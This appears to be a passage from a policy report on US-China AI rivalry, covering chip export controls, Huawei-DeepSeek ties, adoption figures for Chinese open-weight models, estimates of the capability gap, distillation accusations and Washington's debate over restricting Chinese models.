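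At the end of September DeepSeek released versions of its main programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, see this as a trade between Huawei, which has chips but no leading AI laboratory to prove them, and DeepSeek, which has models but "cannot buy the compute it needs". They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. Training a new model from scratch on Ascend chips would be a harder test. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the report of such a plan to a Chinese newspaper that cited industry sources. Li (2026) gives the chip and the year in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*.

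Reuters reported in July 2026, citing three unnamed people, that DeepSeek is also designing its own chip. TMTPost's *Deepseek决定自造“芯脏”* (2026), a Chinese article on the news, says that the project began about a year earlier, is still at an early stage and aims only at inference. DeepSeek had just raised about $7.4 billion, and designing an advanced chip may cost around $500 million. But a design would not solve the shortage of factories, because DeepSeek would still need someone to make the chip.

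### Failure, delay or substitution

The export rule of October 2022 was supposed to keep chips nearly as good as the best out of China, and for a year it failed to do so. But the claim that export controls as a whole failed goes too far, because DeepSeek is still short of compute nearly two years after R1.

The claim that export controls slowed China is better supported. Liang's complaint, China's small share of the world's compute and the high prices on the black market all support it. None of them measures the delay, and some of the gap would exist without the controls, since American companies have spent more.

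The controls also sped up China's effort to replace foreign chips, though they did not start it. China set up its national chip fund in 2014, and MERICS finds that American restrictions strengthened Beijing's existing belief that dependence on foreign chips was dangerous. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of 2,000 companies towards more than 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. So far the change is larger in software than in production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

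## Open release and the balance between US and Chinese AI

China makes few advanced chips, but its companies can still give away good models. One argument is that this weakens American dominance because free weights limit what American companies can charge, developers abroad build products on Chinese models, and China gains influence over other countries' tools and habits.

### From free weights to influence

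When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable chips can sell access to it. These hosts don't have to recover the cost of training, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of running the model. If hosts charge $3 for a task, the owner of a closed model can charge $10 only to customers who think its answer is worth $7 more. In *Has the AI race shifted*, a commentary for Fortune, Shao and Graylin (2026) report, for example, that DeepSeek's V4 Flash came within one point of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on an index of test results and cost 60% less per task, even after OpenAI had cut Luna's price by 80%. They don't show that Chinese competition caused the cut.

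The pressure is weaker at the top of the market, where customers with hard tasks may pay for the strongest models, which are closed. Free weights also don't make a model free to run. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to flanders-china.be's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. At one byte per parameter, the model would take up 2,800 gigabytes, about four times as much as R1. Most users therefore rent access from a cloud company, often a Western one. Chinese developers then need fewer of the chips they struggle to buy, but much of the revenue goes to the host. Amazon offers R1 to its cloud customers and says it doesn't share their inputs and outputs with the models' developers, according to the magazine ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*.

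Developers can also adapt an open-weight model by training it further on their own data. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), reports that Singapore's national AI programme chose Alibaba's Qwen3 as the base for its main language model. Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, admitted that it had based its latest product on a Kimi model, the Associated Press reports in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. Developers who build on a Chinese model learn how it behaves and write software around it, which gives them a reason to choose its successor.

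But developers can also switch to another model. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin cites 2025 data from Cursor in which the most popular model changed nearly every month. A customised model is harder to replace because the developer has to repeat the extra training, but even then developers can move on quickly. Many Chinese laboratories started by building on Meta's open-weight Llama models, as Meinhardt and colleagues recall, and within about two years Chinese companies were competing with Meta.

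The link from popularity to national influence is the hardest to establish. One form of influence is through the model's answers. ChinaFile reports that when researchers at the University of Southern California asked R1 more than 600 politically sensitive questions, it refused fewer than 2% of them, but over 11% of its answers did not match either the question or the model's own reasoning. Users who download the weights can remove some of this bias, and Perplexity soon published a version that it said was free of censorship.

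Another form of influence is commercial. Huawei markets DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud services in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa. A customer there could switch models easily but would still depend on Huawei for the computers. This kind of influence requires China to export data centres, so China's chip shortage limits it. Chinese companies also may not keep releasing their best work openly. The investor James Wang told ChinaFile that they may close their models if they gain a significant lead, and Graylin reports that Alibaba is already debating whether openness costs it too much revenue.

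### What the adoption figures measure

The best-known figures come from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download models. Between August 2024 and August 2025, models from Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of its downloads and models from American developers for 15.8%, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. In September 2025 Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models. Download counts don't show how much a model is used, however, because one copy may serve a million people or sit unused, and an automated system may fetch the same file many times. They also leave out closed models such as ChatGPT, so they compare the two countries only in open models, the part of the market where China is strongest.

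Derivative models are better evidence that developers did some work. In September 2025, 63% of new adapted models on Hugging Face had a Chinese base. That figure excludes versions that companies keep private, and it counts an abandoned experiment the same as a successful product. Graylin puts Qwen's running totals at more than 700 million downloads and 180,000 derivatives. These totals have the same limitations.

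OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to many companies' models, measures actual use. Three Chinese developers were consistently among its top ten in the second half of 2025. In April 2026 four of its six most-used models were Chinese. Graylin calls these the most-used models "globally", which is an overstatement because OpenRouter's figures exclude people who use ChatGPT directly, companies that buy access from OpenAI or Anthropic, and anyone who runs a model on their own machines. Its customers also chose a service that makes prices easy to compare, so they probably favour cheap models more than other buyers do.

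Reporting on Kimi K3 in summer 2026 added few figures. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described American companies as increasingly using Chinese open models because they were cheaper. K3's high rank on Arena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, shows that people liked its answers but doesn't measure adoption. Together, the figures support a Chinese lead among open-weight models from 2025 onwards, but not in AI use overall. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged in September 2025 that DeepSeek still trailed American models in adoption, though it was contributing to a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models.

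### How many months behind

A model can spread widely without being the best, so capability has to be measured separately from adoption. Analysts usually measure the gap by how long a Chinese model takes to match an American one. The most detailed official estimate comes from CAISI (2026), which tested DeepSeek-V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind.

CAISI used a method from school examinations, called item response theory, which estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. Here the students are AI models:

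probability of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))

A computer finds the values that best fit all the results. CAISI then converts capability to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

The gap varied between subjects. In one mathematics competition, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The tests DeepSeek chose suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI's result deserves more weight, because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and developers could not have trained on the private ones. CAISI belongs to the same government department that enforces the export controls,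 but it also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores and found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. In September 2025 it had found DeepSeek behind on cost as well.

Other estimates are smaller, partly because they compare different things. Epoch AI found that every leading model since 2023 on its index, which combines dozens of tests, had been American, so R1 never took the lead. Epoch AI also compared open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, note that this gap had grown slightly from three months in October 2025. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute instead saw the gap narrow from between six and ten months, where it had stood for most of 2025. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts how many days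 open-weight models took to reach earlier top scores.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 Pro with leading US models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | Chinese with US models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight with closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026, in NDTV | Leading Chinese open-weight models with closed models | 4 to 7 months |
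| Graylin, 2026 | Chinese with US models, no method given | 2 to 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with earlier closed models | 93 days |

The estimated gap also depends on how it is calculated. Suppose American models score 150 in January and 156 in July, and a Chinese model scores 153 in October. The Chinese model is nine months behind if compared with the January model, which it beats, and three months behind if compared with the July model, which it doesn't match. A straight line between the two American scores gives a gap of six months. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers fitted lines for this reason, but concedes that they can hide a sudden jump and might therefore be unfair to Kimi K3.

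K3 looked like a jump. When it was released in July 2026, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On a broader index, it trailed only those two models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had caught up.

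But K3 trailed the best American models in tests of hacking skill. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never gained full control, while the best models averaged 20 successes. The evaluators called their results preliminary and tested only this one skill, but it is a demanding one, and K3's weakness there doesn't fit with general parity.

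Percentages can mislead in a similar way. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. A model can score that close to the leader and still be many months behind if the tests are too easy to separate the best models, as the mathematics competition in CAISI's evaluation was.

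By early December 2026, the strongest public models were American and the best open-weight models were Chinese, roughly three months behind on Raschka's measure. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. These estimates exclude unreleased models. The gap between US and Chinese models may grow again. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months, citing export controls, China's immature chip technology and a crackdown on distillation.

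### The distillation dispute

A developer that trains its model on answers from another company's closed model gets some of the benefit of that company's research without paying for it. In early 2025 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this with ChatGPT. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models.

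The US government then took up the complaint. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology adviser, accused foreign companies of exploiting American models and singled out China, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. In July White House officials said that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's most powerful model, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). An official also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House*.

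Outsiders can't easily check such claims. Kyle Chan of Brookings compared finding unauthorised distillation among legitimate requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". The companies that hold the account records compete with the accused companies.

Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* collected replies from Chinese engineers and a lawyer in early 2025. The lawyer doubted that copyright law covered distillation, because a developer who uses only a model's outputs has copied neither its code nor its weights. That argument doesn't settle whether the developer broke the terms on which it bought access. Others cited a Chinese Academy of Sciences study that found high levels of distillation in most leading models, with Claude and Gemini as exceptions. If that is right, distillation was common, but DeepSeek may still have done what OpenAI alleged.

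One engineer made the stronger argument that DeepSeek could have reached the level of R1-Zero without any access to OpenAI's data. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning did not need another model's answers, but it started from the base version of V3, which had already learned from a huge collection of text. If that text included ChatGPT's answers, R1-Zero inherited whatever V3 had learned from them. DeepSeek's denial covers only deliberate distillation, and text from the open web can contain ChatGPT's answers by accident.

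Graylin replies that China produces more than 40% of the world's AI papers and about half of its AI researchers, which makes theft an unlikely explanation for most Chinese progress. This shows that Chinese companies could make advances themselves, but it doesn't rule out distillation. Graylin argues more convincingly that American companies can watch for suspicious use of their closed models, while Chinese companies can't see who trains on the outputs of models that anyone can download.

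Even if DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models, as OpenAI alleges, much of its success was its own. Distillation can transfer knowledge and ways of answering, but it could not have supplied V3's efficient design or the low-level code for its H800 chips. Distillation would weaken the claim about cost, since the $5.6 million would leave out research that OpenAI had paid for. It would also make DeepSeek weaker evidence of what China could do alone, because a company that relies on distillation needs someone else to build the stronger model first.

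### Washington and Chinese open models

After R1, the US government was divided between promoting open models and keeping out Chinese ones. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for leading American open models "founded on American values". By that summer the Commerce Department had drafted rules to protect American supply chains from Chinese open models. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow motion ban on Chinese AI* says advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked the rules.

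The next attempt used the Entity List, which names foreign companies that American firms may not supply without a licence. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A listing mainly restricts what Americans can sell to a company, so it would not by itself stop them from running weights they had already downloaded.

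Kimi K3 revived the idea of banning Chinese models. Axios reported on 20 July that the administration might move against the most advanced ones. Besides the Entity List, officials had considered security warnings and an executive order that would make American companies liable for Chinese models they host. Security was a serious concern because K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the British and American tests, and it completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts. But K3 was due to be available for download a week later. Uko (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that open weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. The government could pressure large cloud companies, but it would struggle to find every private copy.

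American companies were also divided. Huang told Axios that excellent open-source models "should be used", according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, while some lobbyists wanted Washington to treat them as a security threat. Shao and Graylin argued that a ban would force American businesses to pay more than their foreign competitors for similar AI. By late July, the White House seemed to want to preserve open development while taking a hard line on China, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Its AI framework, a voluntary arrangement with developers, then left out open models, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported in August. The framework was far less restrictive than Senator Hawley's proposal to ban imports of Chinese AI technology, but it did not settle how Chinese models should be treated.

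Shen's Fudan colleague Cai Cuihong thought Washington might exclude Chinese models without announcing a ban. In Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), the English version of her August interview, she described how procurement rules, security advisories, legal liability and the Entity List could together make the models too risky for American companies to use. In her view, the Biden administration had tried to limit China's ability to build advanced AI, while the second Trump administration also wanted other countries to adopt American chips, models and standards.

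Cai therefore warns that restrictions could backfire. If they push Chinese companies to build an open-source ecosystem for other countries, low prices and freedom to modify a model will matter more than matching America's closed models. She expects pressure to raise costs first and then prompt a push for substitutes. But she doesn't think it automatically makes China stronger, because poor substitutes could entrench the gap.

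Cai's forecast depends on whether other countries want Chinese models and have the chips to run them. She accepts that chips and computing power remain scarce even when models spread easily. She also lists foreign users' worries about data security and intellectual property among China's difficulties, and American security warnings would probably add to those worries.
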